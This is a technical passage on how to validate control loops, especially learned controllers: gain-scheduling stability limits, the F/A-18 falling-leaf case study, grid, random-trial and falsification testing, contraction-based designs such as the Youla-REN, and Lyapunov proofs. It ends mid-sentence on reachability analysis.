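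The success of gain scheduling depends on how fast the loop moves between points, so it does not show that passing at each point is enough. Shamma and Athans, in *Analysis of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-Varying Plants*, warn that good designs at each point do not guarantee even stability for the complete controller. They give a two-state, continuous-time linear system whose equations change with time but whose eigenvalues stay constant. When its parameter a is 1.5, the eigenvalues are always −0.25 ± 0.66i. The negative real part means that the system would settle if its equations stopped changing at any moment. Because they keep changing, its state can grow in proportion to e^(0.5t).

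The cause is the same amplification that makes the one-state argument fail. Each frozen system first amplifies some deviations and then reduces them. If the equations change in a way that keeps the state in an amplifying phase, the deviations keep growing.

Shamma and Athans also calculate how slow is slow enough. Suppose that with the equations frozen at any moment, a deviation never exceeds m·e^(−λt) times its starting size. Here m is the largest possible amplification and λ is the eventual rate of decay. The moving system is certain to decay at a rate of at least η if its matrix never changes faster than

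(λ − η)² / (4m·ln m)

With λ = 1, η = 0.5 and m = 2, the limit is 0.045 per unit of time. Doubling m to 4 reduces it to 0.011. If m is 1, there is no amplification and ln m is zero, so the equations may change at any speed. The bound restricts only the speed of change, so the gains can vary over a wide range if they do so slowly.

The condition is sufficient but often stricter than necessary. Fast changes destabilize the loop only if the amplifying phases line up, and in many loops they don't. A controller that exceeds the limit may therefore be stable, but the engineer needs other evidence to show that it is.

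In *Guaranteed Properties for Nonlinear Gain Scheduled Control Systems* (1988), Shamma and Athans extend the analysis to nonlinear plants. Their results support two rules of thumb: the quantity that selects the gains should vary slowly and capture the plant's nonlinearity. A planned path between operating points must also avoid exciting fast behaviour that the plant model leaves out. Even then, the guarantee covers only sufficiently small deviations and disturbances. *Gain Scheduling* (1992) likewise describes the practice of the time as limited to slow variations.

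Many learned policies break the first rule. The example policy selects its gain from the error, which jumps as soon as someone changes the setpoint. In the counterexample of Heath and colleagues, the effective gain changes at every sample. An engineer who has tested a scheduled controller at ten production rates and knows that the rate drifts over hours can argue that the loop stays near one of the tested conditions while it settles. The engineer can't make the same argument from ten test points on a policy whose gain depends on the error.

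Changing the setpoint gradually can restore part of the argument. The example policy oscillates forever after the setpoint jumps from 56% to 60%. If the operator's software spreads the same change over eight samples, at 0.5 points per sample, the error rises through 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 but never reaches 1 point. The policy stays in its low-gain band and the level settles at 60%. Limiting how fast the setpoint changes is therefore an easy precaution, but it does not limit disturbances, and a sudden change in the draw can still cause a large error.

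Shamma and Athans also point out that an engineer can write a controller's internal state in different ways without changing its behaviour at any fixed operating point. Once the operating point moves, these versions can behave differently, and one may be stable while another is not. Two recurrent policies could likewise give identical records in every test at a fixed operating point and still differ during a move between points, so only a test of the move itself can distinguish them.

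### The F/A-18 and the falling leaf

The US Navy's F/A-18 Hornet is an example of how aircraft can be lost when a control system passes local checks but fails under large disturbances. Its flight control computers move the control surfaces according to a fixed set of rules, called a control law. The original law passed an extensive validation programme, but in service the aircraft sometimes entered an out-of-control motion called the falling leaf, in which it rolls and yaws from side to side while losing height.

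In a master's thesis on flight tests of new Hornet control software, Mitchell (2004) describes the falling leaf motion from flight data and his experience as a Navy test pilot. Each swing takes four to six seconds, with little or no damping. The angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, typically varies between −10 and 70 degrees. An aircraft generally loses about 12,000 feet before it recovers, and occasionally as much as 24,000. Mitchell attributes 18 of 20 Navy Hornet losses in out-of-control flight to the falling leaf.

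In 1990 the manufacturer proposed a remedy that would feed back the sideslip, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft from the side, and its rate of change. Pilots worried that this would make the aircraft less manoeuvrable, and the Navy withheld its support in 1993. Engineers later used the idea in a revised control law for the F/A-18E/F Super Hornet, and aggressive flight tests showed that it suppressed the falling leaf. The older Hornets then received a similar software upgrade.

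The recovery procedure also shows the risk of relying on a small test programme. For nearly 20 years, the manual told pilots to push the stick fully forward. Mitchell reports that this advice rested only on simulation until a five-flight test in 1999 showed that it made matters worse. The test report described releasing the controls as "very dependable", and the Navy changed the manual. Seven more falling-leaf mishaps followed between 2000 and 2004, and Mitchell considers the report's conclusion overly optimistic.

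#### What the linear checks found

Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas, in *Susceptibility of F/A-18 Flight Control Laws to the Falling Leaf Mode*, compared the old and revised laws at eight trim conditions, the aviation term for operating points. All eight were at 350 feet per second and 25,000 feet, with bank angles of 0, 10, 25 or 35 degrees and sideslip of 0 or 10 degrees. At each condition they linearised the aircraft and calculated how much error the loop would tolerate.

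The table gives the results for the condition with the worst margins. A gain margin of 6 dB is a factor of two, and 20 dB is a factor of ten. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop tolerates, measured in degrees of one oscillation. Certification typically requires at least 6 dB and 45 degrees.

| Control surface | Gain margin, old law | Gain margin, revised law | Phase margin, old law | Phase margin, revised law |
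|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aileron | 43.4 dB | 37.1 dB | Unlimited | 93.6° |
| Rudder | 21.8 dB | 21.7 dB | 69.5° | 70.8° |
| Stabilator | Unlimited | Unlimited | 90.4° | 90.4° |

Both laws pass easily, and the old one has the larger aileron margins. Nobody could tell from these numbers which law had lost aircraft. The old law's rudder margin is a factor of about 12, so its losses did not come from engineers setting a margin too low.

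A more demanding linear analysis did separate the two laws. When Chakraborty and colleagues allowed modelling errors to couple the three control channels, the revised law tolerated errors about 50% larger. Its stability margin was 0.82 against 0.54 in turns without sideslip, and 0.49 against 0.33 in turns with it. A linear check that varies each channel separately can therefore miss a weakness in how the channels interact. But even this analysis only ranks the two laws, because the falling leaf is a nonlinear motion that the linear models cannot reproduce.

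#### How far the aircraft can be from trim and still recover

In the second part of the study, Chakraborty and colleagues estimated each law's region of attraction at one condition, a 35-degree banked turn without sideslip. Their model has seven states: sideslip, angle of attack, roll rate, pitch rate, yaw rate, bank angle and one internal controller state.

The size β combines the seven deviations from trim into one number. It is the sum of their squares after each deviation is divided by a typical range, such as 10 degrees for sideslip or 25 degrees for angle of attack. A state with 10 degrees of extra sideslip and no other deviation has β = 1, and 20 degrees gives β = 4. All the states up to a given β form an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, around the trim condition. The aim is to find the largest ellipsoid in which every starting state recovers.

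A search by simulation gives an upper bound on the size of the safe ellipsoid. The computer picks random starts on the surface of a large ellipsoid and shrinks it slightly each time a run diverges. One diverging run proves that the safe ellipsoid is smaller than the one being tested. Runs that recover don't rule out divergence from the starts between them, so Chakraborty and colleagues use a mathematical proof for the lower bound.

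| Control law | Every start recovers up to | At least one start diverges at | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | β = 2.006 | β = 2.298 | 2 million |
| Revised | β = 4.299 | β = 5.895 | 2 million |

One sentence of the paper gives the last bound as 5.836, but the diverging start that it lists works out at 5.895.

The revised law's safe ellipsoid is therefore between 1.9 and 2.9 times as large as the old law's, measured by β. Because β scales with the square of the deviations, the difference in actual angles is smaller. Based on the two lower bounds, the deviations from which recovery is certain are about 46% larger in every direction under the revised law. With everything else at trim, the sideslip limit rises from 14 degrees to 21. Chakraborty and colleagues also report a 14-fold increase in volume, which is correct but sounds more dramatic than it is, because it compounds the 46% increase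 across seven dimensions.

The edge of the region is sharp. For each control law, Chakraborty and colleagues took the diverging start that set the upper bound and reduced all its deviations by 0.5%, and the aircraft recovered. A test could start that close to failure and still pass.

The linearised model gives very little information about the size of the region. For the old law, a proof based on that model alone guarantees recovery only up to β = 0.0051, which covers less than one degree of sideslip. The better proof guarantees recovery up to a β about 400 times larger for the same aircraft and controller.

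#### What the case can and cannot support

These numbers apply to a simplified model. Chakraborty and colleagues left out the limits on how far and how fast the control surfaces can move, although saturation alone can sustain an oscillation, as it does in Heath and colleagues' loop. They also held the speed constant and replaced the aircraft's equations with cubic polynomials. The polynomial approximation was off by 10% or more at about 10% of the points they checked.

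The old law's safe ellipsoid also extends down to an angle of attack of about −15 degrees, while the flight data the model is based on start at 5 or 10 degrees. The comparison between the two laws is more trustworthy than the estimated size of either safe region, because both estimates share most of these simplifications.

The link to the falling leaf is also indirect. The researchers used simulations to search for runs that diverged, so a run that settled into a steady oscillation would not have counted. They did reproduce the falling leaf with their full aircraft model, starting at 20 degrees of sideslip and an angle of attack of 40 degrees, but with the control inputs set to zero. The calculation therefore doesn't prove that a law with a larger region of attraction keeps the aircraft out of the falling leaf more often, though this is plausible and consistent with the flight tests.

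Both control laws in the study are linear, with fixed gains, so all the nonlinearity comes from the aircraft. The case shows that a controller can have good margins at every analysed trim condition and still fail seriously away from them, even when engineers can read the whole controller from a few gains. It is not evidence that learned policies fail in this way, but a learned policy on the same aircraft would add its own changes of gain to those of the aerodynamics.

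## How many tests it takes to cover an operating range

Engineers can cover an operating range by testing a grid of conditions, testing random conditions, or using an optimiser to search for failures. If every test passes, a grid supports a claim about the points tested, and random tests support an upper limit on how often the loop fails, while an optimiser's search supports a much weaker claim than either.

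### Grids

Suppose an engineer tests ten levels of every input that matters. Two inputs need 10 × 10 = 100 tests, and n inputs need 10ⁿ. At an hour per test, the plant time grows as follows:

| Inputs | Tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 hours |
| 4 | 10,000 | about 417 days |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | about 114 years |

This allows one test per operating point, but a loop can also fail while it moves between points. With 100 operating points, there are 9,900 possible moves from one to another.

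A policy can read more inputs than the tests need to vary. Hartmann and colleagues' levitation network reads 150 magnetic field values, but these depend mainly on six numbers that describe the plate's position and tilt. Covering even six inputs takes too many runs if each test lasts an hour, so most large grids run in a simulator. With ten values for each input, a six-input grid takes a million runs, which one computer can finish in less than 12 days at one second per run. A ten-input grid would take 317 years.

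In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) tested a learned policy for the J-turn, a stunt in which a reversing car spins 180 degrees and drives on forwards. They used a six-dimensional grid, varying the weather, the time of day, the wait before the start, how long the run continued after the manoeuvre, and the speed and heading thresholds at which the controller switches phase. They kept the grid to 1,152 simulations by using only two to four levels per dimension. A run passed if the car turned by 170 to 190 degrees and had stopped spinning and sliding when the manoeuvre ended.

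Only 195 runs (16.9%) passed, whereas the policy's developers had reported 90.11% on dry asphalt from a single starting condition. The share of passes on a grid depends on which levels the engineer put in it, so 16.9% is not the policy's success rate on real roads. The policy itself sets the two thresholds, so changing them tests different control schedules. A quarter of the runs also began half a second after the simulator placed the car on the road, when it was probably still settling on its suspension, and none of those passed. Without these early starts, 75% of the runs with the best pair of thresholds passed.

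The grid was more useful for showing how the conditions interact. A later switch in heading helped when the speed threshold was 10 m/s, but prevented the car from completing the turn when the threshold was 6 m/s. Tests that varied one threshold at a time would not have shown this.

Chandra Shekar and colleagues also tried to save runs with an adaptive grid. The method tests the corners first, then halves the distance between passing and failing points, tries some central points, and finally tests the neighbours of every pass. It used 631 runs and found 181 of the 195 passes. The other 14 were in two small islands, where all 68 points it sampled had failed. Missing a safe island only makes the usable operating range smaller, but in a mostly safe range the same method could miss a small island of failures.

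#### Errors in the simulator

A simulated grid supports claims about the plant only as far as the simulator is accurate. Chandra Shekar and colleagues checked their simulator against two J-turns in a real Mini Cooper. The real car turned by 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, close to the simulated average of 181.6 for passing runs. However, the simulator gave a peak sideways acceleration 3.5 to 11 times higher than the real car's and about a tenth of its body roll. The real car was slower, which explains part of the difference, but the simulated runs also reached about ten times the force that friction allows. The grid is therefore better evidence about heading than about the risk of rolling over.

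*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that a simulator can be accurate on average but wrong about extreme values. It advises anyone making a safety claim to compare the extremes with real data, as well as the averages. That is hard in dangerous conditions, and both real J-turns took place at low speed, where the simulator had predicted success.

### Carrying a result between grid points

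A test result can cover nearby untested states if the engineer knows how fast the loop can pull two runs apart. Suppose both runs have the same setpoint and disturbances, and one sample stretches the gap between their states by at most a factor L. The next sample stretches it by at most L again, so after T samples

gap ≤ Lᵀ × (starting gap)

After ten samples, the gap can be about 58 times the starting gap with L = 1.5, but at most about 0.35 times with L = 0.9.

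The example policy has L = 1.5 at a setpoint of 60%, because its higher gain of 2.5 multiplies small differences by −1.5. If two runs start with errors of 3.9 and 4.1 points, the gap between them grows from 0.2 to 0.3, 0.45 and 0.675 points, and eventually one run settles while the other oscillates forever.

A grid of tests has to be very fine, even for a system with one state. To predict the level to within 2 points after ten samples, the engineer needs a tested starting level within 2/58 = 0.035 points of the actual one, because the difference between them grows about 58-fold in that time. Covering a range of 100 points therefore takes about 1,440 starting levels. Predicting 20 samples ahead takes about 83,000.

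#### Contraction

If L is below 1 throughout a region that the loop never leaves, the loop is contracting there. More generally, a loop is contracting if any two runs with the same inputs approach each other at an exponential rate. Tran, Rüffer and Kellett (2016), in *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems*, write the condition as

gap after k samples ≤ κ × (starting gap) × λ⁻ᵏ, with κ ≥ 1 and λ > 1

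The factor κ lets the gap grow for a while before it shrinks. With L = 0.9, κ is 1 and λ is 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11.

Contraction is a stronger property than stability at an operating point. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) explains that ordinary stability analysis tests whether runs approach the equilibrium, while contraction requires any two runs to approach each other.

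It also rules out growth like that in Cima and colleagues' counterexample, where every eigenvalue was 0.5. Tran and colleagues prove that a smooth loop is contracting exactly when there is a suitable measure of distance by which every small difference shrinks at every sample. Eigenvalues alone do not guarantee that such a measure exists. A ReLU policy is not smooth at its region borders, so there the engineer has to work with the gaps directly.

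With contraction, a test result also applies to nearby starts. Suppose L is 0.9, the error must stay below 5 points, and a recorded run peaked at 4 points. Every start less than 1 point away also passes, because the gap between the two runs never exceeds its starting value. Two starts 2 points apart therefore cover everything between them, if the recorded runs from both have this 1-point margin.

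A small difference in the disturbance also has a limited effect. If it adds at most w to the gap at each sample, the gap eventually stays below w/(1 − L), or 10w when L is 0.9. A difference of 0.05 points per sample in the draw therefore adds at most 0.5 points to the gap.

Step tests can't establish L, because an untested pair of states may separate faster than any tested pair. The engineer has to calculate L from the policy's weights and a model of the plant, or use a controller built to contract. A value above 1 doesn't prove that a loop is bad. The example policy also has L = 1.5 at a setpoint of 40%, where it settles from every level in the tank.

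### Random trials

Random trials don't require a value for L, and the number of trials doesn't depend on the number of inputs. The engineer first decides how often each condition should occur, then draws every test independently from that distribution.

If each run fails with probability p, the chance that N independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ᴺ. For 95% confidence, the engineer finds the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

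(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1%, N is 298.1, which rounds up to 299. A loop that fails at least 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing all 299 trials.

| Passes with no failure | Claim at 95% confidence | Time at an hour per test |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | Fails less than 5% of the time | 2.5 days |
| 299 | Less than 1% | 12.5 days |
| 2,995 | Less than 0.1% | 125 days |
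| 29,956 | Less than 0.01% | 3.4 years |

For six inputs, these tests take 12.5 days instead of the 114 years needed for the full grid, but they only establish an upper bound on the share of conditions that fail and don't show where those failures occur.

For example, suppose 0.5% of the setpoint steps on the example tank are between 4 and 6 points, all other steps are smaller, and every step ends at 60%. The policy then fails on 0.5% of steps. It has a 22% chance of passing all 299 random trials, and the resulting claim that it fails on less than 1% of steps would be true. But if the operator makes 20 steps a day, the tank will start a lasting oscillation about once every ten days.

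The claim also holds only for the distribution that the engineer sampled. If a new production schedule raises the share of steps between 4 and 6 points to 10%, the same policy will fail on one step in ten. The trials give no evidence about conditions that the distribution left out, such as a sensor fault, and little about conditions that rarely came up.

The engineer can't discard a failed trial and keep testing until 299 passes come in a row. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 trials to support the same claim, and the engineer must choose that plan before testing starts. If the engineer retrains the policy after a failure, the count restarts at zero. Testing many candidates also weakens the claim, because among 20 policies that each fail 1% of the time, about one will pass 299 trials by luck.

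Random trials can also put a bound on a measurement such as overshoot. *Randomized and robust methods for uncertain systems using R-RoMulOC* (2016) describes software that estimates the worst case as the worst value in a random sample. *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control* (2008) credits sample sizes for this kind of estimate to Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, and to Khargonekar and Tikku. It again takes 299 trials to show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of conditions would give a larger overshoot than the largest one recorded, though the overshoot in those conditions could be far larger.

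Estimating the failure probability itself takes many more runs. The same software uses the Chernoff bound for this, which requires 18,445 runs for an estimate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence.

### A stability guarantee from a finite number of runs

Passing a random trial shows only how the loop behaves during the run, whereas stability concerns what it does afterwards. In *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to infer stability from M recorded runs of T steps each, without a model of the plant. They call a loop stable if the average squared distance from the target goes to zero from every start in some region around the target.

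Their method uses a Lyapunov function V, a number that is never negative and works like stored energy. If V keeps falling on average, the state approaches the target. At each step, the engineer calculates

V(next state) − V(present state) + α₃c

Here c is the squared distance from the target, capped at a maximum c̄, and α₃ is a small positive constant. If the average over all MT steps is −ε or lower, the theorem gives a confidence of at least

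1 − exp(−2M((ε − 2b₁Tᵞ⁻¹)/b₂)²)

The constants are b₁ = (α₂ + α₃)c̄ and b₂ = (2α₂ + α₃)c̄, where α₂ is chosen so that V never exceeds α₂c. The theorem also requires T to be at least (b₁/ε)^(1/(1−γ)).

Han and colleagues assume that the states visited under the policy settle into a single long-run distribution, that they do so at a minimum speed described by a constant γ between 0 and 1, and that tests can start from any state near the target. An engineer with only a set of records would find the first two assumptions hard to check.

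L-REINFORCE, a training algorithm based on this theorem, was tested on Cartpole, a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. The policy pushes the cart with a force of −10, 0 or 10 newtons. From several starting positions, the L-REINFORCE policy brought the cart and pole to rest at the target, while a policy trained with the older REINFORCE algorithm kept swinging the pole and did not settle in position. This suggests that the training method helps on this task, but the experiment doesn't test the guarantee.

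A more basic problem with the guarantee is that its two conditions can't both hold. Along one run, the changes in V add up to its last value minus its first. V starts no higher than α₂c̄ and can't go below zero, so its average fall per step is at most α₂c̄/T. An average change of −ε per step is therefore possible only if T is at most α₂c̄/ε. But the theorem requires T to be at least (b₁/ε)^(1/(1−γ)), which is always larger, since b₁ is larger than α₂c̄ and the exponent is above 1.

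Therefore, no set of records can meet the theorem's conditions as printed. The Cartpole training runs were also too short. With the published values of ε = 0.0001, α₃ = 0.005 and c̄ = 1,000, the length T would have to exceed 50,000, but the runs had 250 steps. An engineer can't yet use this result to decide how many tests are enough.

### Searching for failures

An optimiser uses the result of each test to choose the next one. Engineers call this falsification because the aim is to find an input that violates a stated requirement. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes falsification from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure.

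The optimiser needs a score that shows how close a run came to failing. Suppose the level in the example tank at 60% must not overshoot by more than 4 points. The score is then 4 minus the overshoot, and a negative score is a failure. A 2-point step overshoots by 1 point and scores 3, and a 3-point step scores 1.5. The score falls as the step grows, so the optimiser tries larger steps. A 5-point step overshoots by 5 points and scores −1, which is a failure.

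A local search that starts at a step of 10.5 points may stop there. Because of the valve's limit, steps of 10.2, 10.5 and 10.8 points all avoid overshoot. They all score 4, so the search has no direction to follow. Practical optimisers therefore restart from new places or mix in random moves.

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight such tools in a yearly competition. One benchmark is a neural controller that holds a magnet at a setpoint above an electromagnet. The tools choose a series of setpoint changes over 40 seconds. Whenever the error exceeds a tolerance, it must return to the tolerated range within two seconds and stay there for one second. Each tool had ten trials of up to 1,500 simulations.

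With the looser of two tolerances, about 4% of the setpoint, random search found no failures in ten trials. Its 15,000 passing simulations support the claim that fewer than 0.02% of inputs sampled this way fail. ForeSee, a tool that combines tree search with numerical optimisation, found failures in nine of its ten trials, after an average of 326 simulations. The tools could choose their own input format, so the difference may not be due entirely to the optimiser.

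When the rules fixed the input as three constant setpoints, random search found a failure in four of ten trials, which works out to about one failure in 2,600 runs. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) measures how hard a failure is to find by the share of random runs that fail. At a rate of one in 2,600, an engineer who did 299 random runs would have an 89% chance of seeing no failure. A tool that uses the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs found a failure in all ten trials, after 170 simulations on average.

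The easiest failure for a search to find may be too unlikely to matter, such as one that occurs only when ten unlikely disturbances coincide. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes adaptive stress testing, which tries to avoid this by favouring failures that are likely to occur. A second learning agent chooses the disturbances for the system under test. The results, like those of random trials, depend on the engineer's estimate of how likely each disturbance is.

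Falsification methods also often converge on a single failure mode, as *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) notes. After fixing that failure, the engineer has to search again, because the first search may never have covered other parts of the operating range.

#### When a search finds nothing

If an optimiser searches for failures and finds none, the result doesn't put an upper bound on the probability of failure, because the tests weren't drawn independently from a known distribution. They may have clustered around a minimum where the controller doesn't fail. Even simulating two million starting states for each F/A-18 control law could not prove that the aircraft recovers from every starting state in a region.

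A failed search can wrongly suggest that a controller is safe. One example is a steam condenser with a recurrent neural controller, where the pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a 35-second run. None of the tools that reported results on this requirement in 2026 found a failure. But *ARCH-COMP 2019 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2019) lists a failure in all 50 trials of the tool S-TaLiRo, after 62 simulations on average, for the same requirement and input range. S-TaLiRo combined a global search with a local one based on optimal control, and it could vary the timing of the input changes.

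Some search tools also try to bound the probability of failure. Part-X, for example, divides the input space into regions and estimates what share of the space leads to failure. In the 2026 competition, it estimated that at most 0.0027% of the input space leads to failure for the steam condenser when the input has 20 constant segments.

These bounds need checking too. For one requirement on a simulated car gearbox, Part-X gave an upper bound that rounds to zero, although it had found failures in all ten trials. Random search with the same requirement and input rules took 74 runs on average to find a failure, which suggests that more than 1% of inputs fail. Khandait and colleagues publish the bounds without analysing them in depth.

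## Designs and proofs that reduce the testing needed

Even hundreds of random trials only put an upper bound on how often a control loop fails. An engineer who can't run that many, or who needs a stronger claim, can choose a design whose structure determines how it behaves between the tested conditions, or prove properties of a trained network. Both approaches reduce how much testing the controller needs, but they restrict what it can do or require a better model of the plant.

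### Letting learning choose fixed gains

The simplest option is to keep the PID formula and use reinforcement learning only to choose its gains. *Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers* (2020) does this with random search, which tries random changes to the gains and uses the results to choose the next gains. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* describes later work by Lawrence and colleagues, who used a PID controller instead of a deep network as the policy so that it could run on existing PID hardware.

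The engineer doesn't have to test the training process, because once training stops, the controller is a formula with three known gains. Step tests then show as much as they would if a person had chosen those gains. On the example tank, any fixed gain between 0 and 2 brings the level back from every starting point, whichever algorithm found it.

If tuning continues on the running plant, the engineer also has to consider the tuner proposing bad gains. The method in *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tries each set of gains for a whole run, but returns to a baseline set if a running score passes a limit. On a linear plant, the baseline loop recovers from any state the trial leaves it in. The level could still pass a safety limit before the switch, so the switch needs its own test.

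Fixed gains reduce performance on a plant whose own gain varies widely, and in extreme cases no single set of gains works over the whole range.

### Gains that a network reschedules

*Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* tries to avoid this limitation on a simulated reactor. At every time step, a network with three layers of 16 ReLU units reads recent measurements and setpoints and chooses new PID gains. The PID formula then calculates the change in the controller's output. If it calculated the output itself, doubling the gain would also double the part that comes from accumulated error, suddenly jolting the plant.

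The researchers trained the controller on product concentrations between 0.1 and 0.8 mol/m³. The scores in the table combine squared errors and control effort, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Test | Fixed PID gains | Network choosing PID gains | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setpoints 0.075, 0.45 and 0.75 | −1.77 | −1.33 | −2.08 |
| Setpoints 0.45 and 0.88 | −6.81, unstable | −4.04, unstable | Not reported |
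| Setpoints 0.45 and 0.88, after training up to the reactor's maximum | Not applicable | −2.07, stable | Not reported |
| Unmeasured change in feed concentration | Not reported | −1.38 | −1.76 |

The first test gives little evidence about extrapolation, because its score also covers two setpoints inside the training range. The researchers call the advantage over fixed gains in that test marginal. The feed change was between values used in training.

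The 0.88 setpoint tests extrapolation more clearly, and the network failed there. Near that concentration, extra heat speeds up a second reaction that consumes the product, so the plant's gain shrinks and eventually changes sign. The network kept its proportional gain large and positive, as the fixed controller did. After further training that included this region, the network lowered the gain and the loop was stable, but 0.88 was then inside the training range.

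The PID layer doesn't guarantee stability, though the researchers credit it with inherent stabilising properties. It does make the controller respond to the error, which probably helped early in training. But the example policy that oscillates at a setpoint of 60% is itself a proportional controller whose gain varies with the error. Dividing its output by the error gives a gain of 0.5 at an error of 1 point, 1.5 at 2 points and 2 at 4 points, where the lasting oscillation begins.

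A few step tests are therefore no longer enough when a network changes the gains during the response. Limiting the gains to a stable range keeps the one-state tank stable, but it can fail with two states, as Heath and colleagues' loop shows. A safer compromise is to have the network base the gains on something that changes slowly, such as the production rate, and hold them while the loop settles. On a nearly linear plant, a step test at one production rate then also predicts the response to other step sizes at that rate.

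### Building stability into the network

*React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the Youla-REN, a controller whose stability does not depend on its trained weights. The idea comes from linear control. In the 1970s, Youla and Kučera separately showed how to write every controller that stabilises a linear plant as one known stabilising controller plus a freely chosen stable system. This became a standard tool of robust control, the branch of control theory that deals with imperfect plant models. In 2011, Roberts, Manchester and Tedrake proposed using it for reinforcement learning on linear plants.

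The Youla-REN works as follows:

1. The engineer designs a base controller that already stabilises the plant.
2. An observer, which is a model of the plant running in software, receives the same commands as the plant and predicts each measurement.
3. The controller subtracts the prediction from the actual measurement. Barbara and colleagues call the difference a surprise.
4. A recurrent network converts the surprises into a correction, which the controller adds to the base controller's output. The network can also read known inputs such as the setpoint.
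5. The network is a recurrent equilibrium network (REN). A formula turns the numbers that training adjusts into weights for which the network is always contracting, so any two copies with the same inputs converge. Ordinary training can't produce an unstable network.

On the example tank, the base controller can be the proportional one with a gain of 0.5. The observer predicts the next level by adding the commanded inflow to the present level. If the draw rises by 1 cm per sample, every measurement is then 1 cm below its prediction. The base controller alone lets the error grow to 2 cm. If the network adds 1 cm of inflow for each centimetre of this shortfall, the successive errors are 0, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 cm, and they keep shrinking toward zero.

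The correction doesn't change the surprise, because the observer includes the correction in its prediction. The network is therefore not part of a feedback loop. Even if it added 10 cm for each centimetre of surprise, the tank would remain stable, although the level would settle 18 cm too high.

If the model is wrong, the network is back in a feedback loop, because each correction causes a new prediction error. For example, if the valve delivers 20% more than the observer predicts, the tank becomes unstable when the network adds more than 3.5 cm for each centimetre of prediction error.

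#### What the design guarantees

The guarantee depends on the plant:

| Plant | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Linear | Runs with the same inputs converge, and small changes in a disturbance have small effects |
| Nonlinear, with every state measured exactly | The same |
| Nonlinear, with some states unmeasured or noisy | A disturbed run stays near the undisturbed one, within a distance proportional to the disturbance |

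The proof for the last row assumes that the plant with its base controller is contracting, that the observer is contracting, and that the observer matches the plant exactly when there is no disturbance. For the other two kinds of plant, Barbara and colleagues also prove that their design can reproduce every controller that makes the loop contracting in this way.

The weaker guarantee in the last row allows oscillation. In Barbara and colleagues' counterexample, the plant's next state is 0.5|x| + u + w, where w is a disturbance unseen by the observer. In place of the network, a simple rule sets u to 2.5 minus five times the surprise, or to zero if that result is positive. With w fixed at 2, the plant's state settles at −1.44 if it starts at 0 and the observer starts at −1. If the plant starts at −1 and the observer at 0, the plant's state ends up cycling through about 6.3, −0.9 and −9.3. A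 load test on this loop could therefore show it settling or oscillating, depending on the states of the plant and observer before the test.

The paper shows that limiting the network's gain can restore the stronger guarantee. The limit depends on how strongly the correction affects the surprise, and the engineer has to estimate that effect from the plant model.

Valve limits can also break the assumptions. If two runs of the example tank start far below the setpoint, the valve is fully open in both, and the gap between them stays the same until one gets closer to the setpoint. The base loop is therefore not contracting over the whole range, and the engineer has to restrict the guarantee or analyse the limits separately.

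#### What its experiments showed

Barbara and colleagues ran three experiments, all in simulation. In the first, they trained the controller on a three-state nonlinear plant, penalising only control effort. Doing nothing would have used the least effort, but it makes this plant unstable. The Youla-REN used less control effort than the base controller and kept the loop stable.

The second experiment used a two-state linear plant whose best controller has almost no stability margin. The researchers trained the Youla-REN policies on 100-second runs, along with comparison policies that added a network directly to the same base controller, without an observer. Some of the comparison policies looked stable for the full 100 seconds but became unstable in longer runs, so passing a test as long as the training runs did not show that a policy would stay stable beyond them. The Youla-REN policies remained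 stable in the longer runs.

The third plant was a linearised cart and pole, with a pole mass between 0.14 and 0.35 kg. A standard recurrent network added to the base controller worked for most masses but was unstable for the lightest poles. The Youla-REN, with a limit on its gain, was stable over the whole range.

The researchers acknowledge that longer training runs or more tuning might have produced stable ordinary policies. Two of the three plants were linear, so the experiments support the design more strongly for linear plants than for nonlinear ones. The design requires a base controller and an accurate observer, and an engineer who has both already knows a lot about the plant.

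### Proving that a trained network is stable

If the network already exists, an engineer can try to prove a property of it. For stability, the usual tool is again a Lyapunov function V. For a proof, V has to be zero at the operating point, positive elsewhere, and fall at every sample throughout some region:

V(next state) < V(present state)

A loop that starts in a set V ≤ c inside the region then never leaves that set. If the region is bounded and the loop is continuous, as is usual, the loop also returns to the operating point from every state in the set.

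For the example policy at 60%, V can be the square of the error. Errors of up to 1 point halve at every sample. An error e between 1 and 4 points becomes 2 − 1.5e, which is smaller in size than e, and negative errors behave the same way. V therefore falls for every error of less than 4 points. This calculation covers every step size below 4 points, which no number of step tests could do. It does not cover the 7-point step, which also settles.

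V is harder to find for systems with more state variables. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* uses one neural network for the controller and another for V. Training checks only a finite set of states, but the proof has to cover every state in the region. A common method therefore alternates between two programs. One proposes V, and often the controller too, and the other searches for a state where V does not decrease. The method adds each such state to the training data.

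This resembles the falsification searches used for testing, but it can also prove that no violating state exists. The proof comes from an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of formulas.

### Computing every possible trajectory

Reachability analysis calculates a set that contains every trajectory from a given set of starting states. If the calculated set contains no unsafe states, the loop is safe for the period analysed.

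Suppose a setpoint step to 60% leaves the example policy with an error anywhere between 2 and 3 points. Following the whole range through the loop gives:

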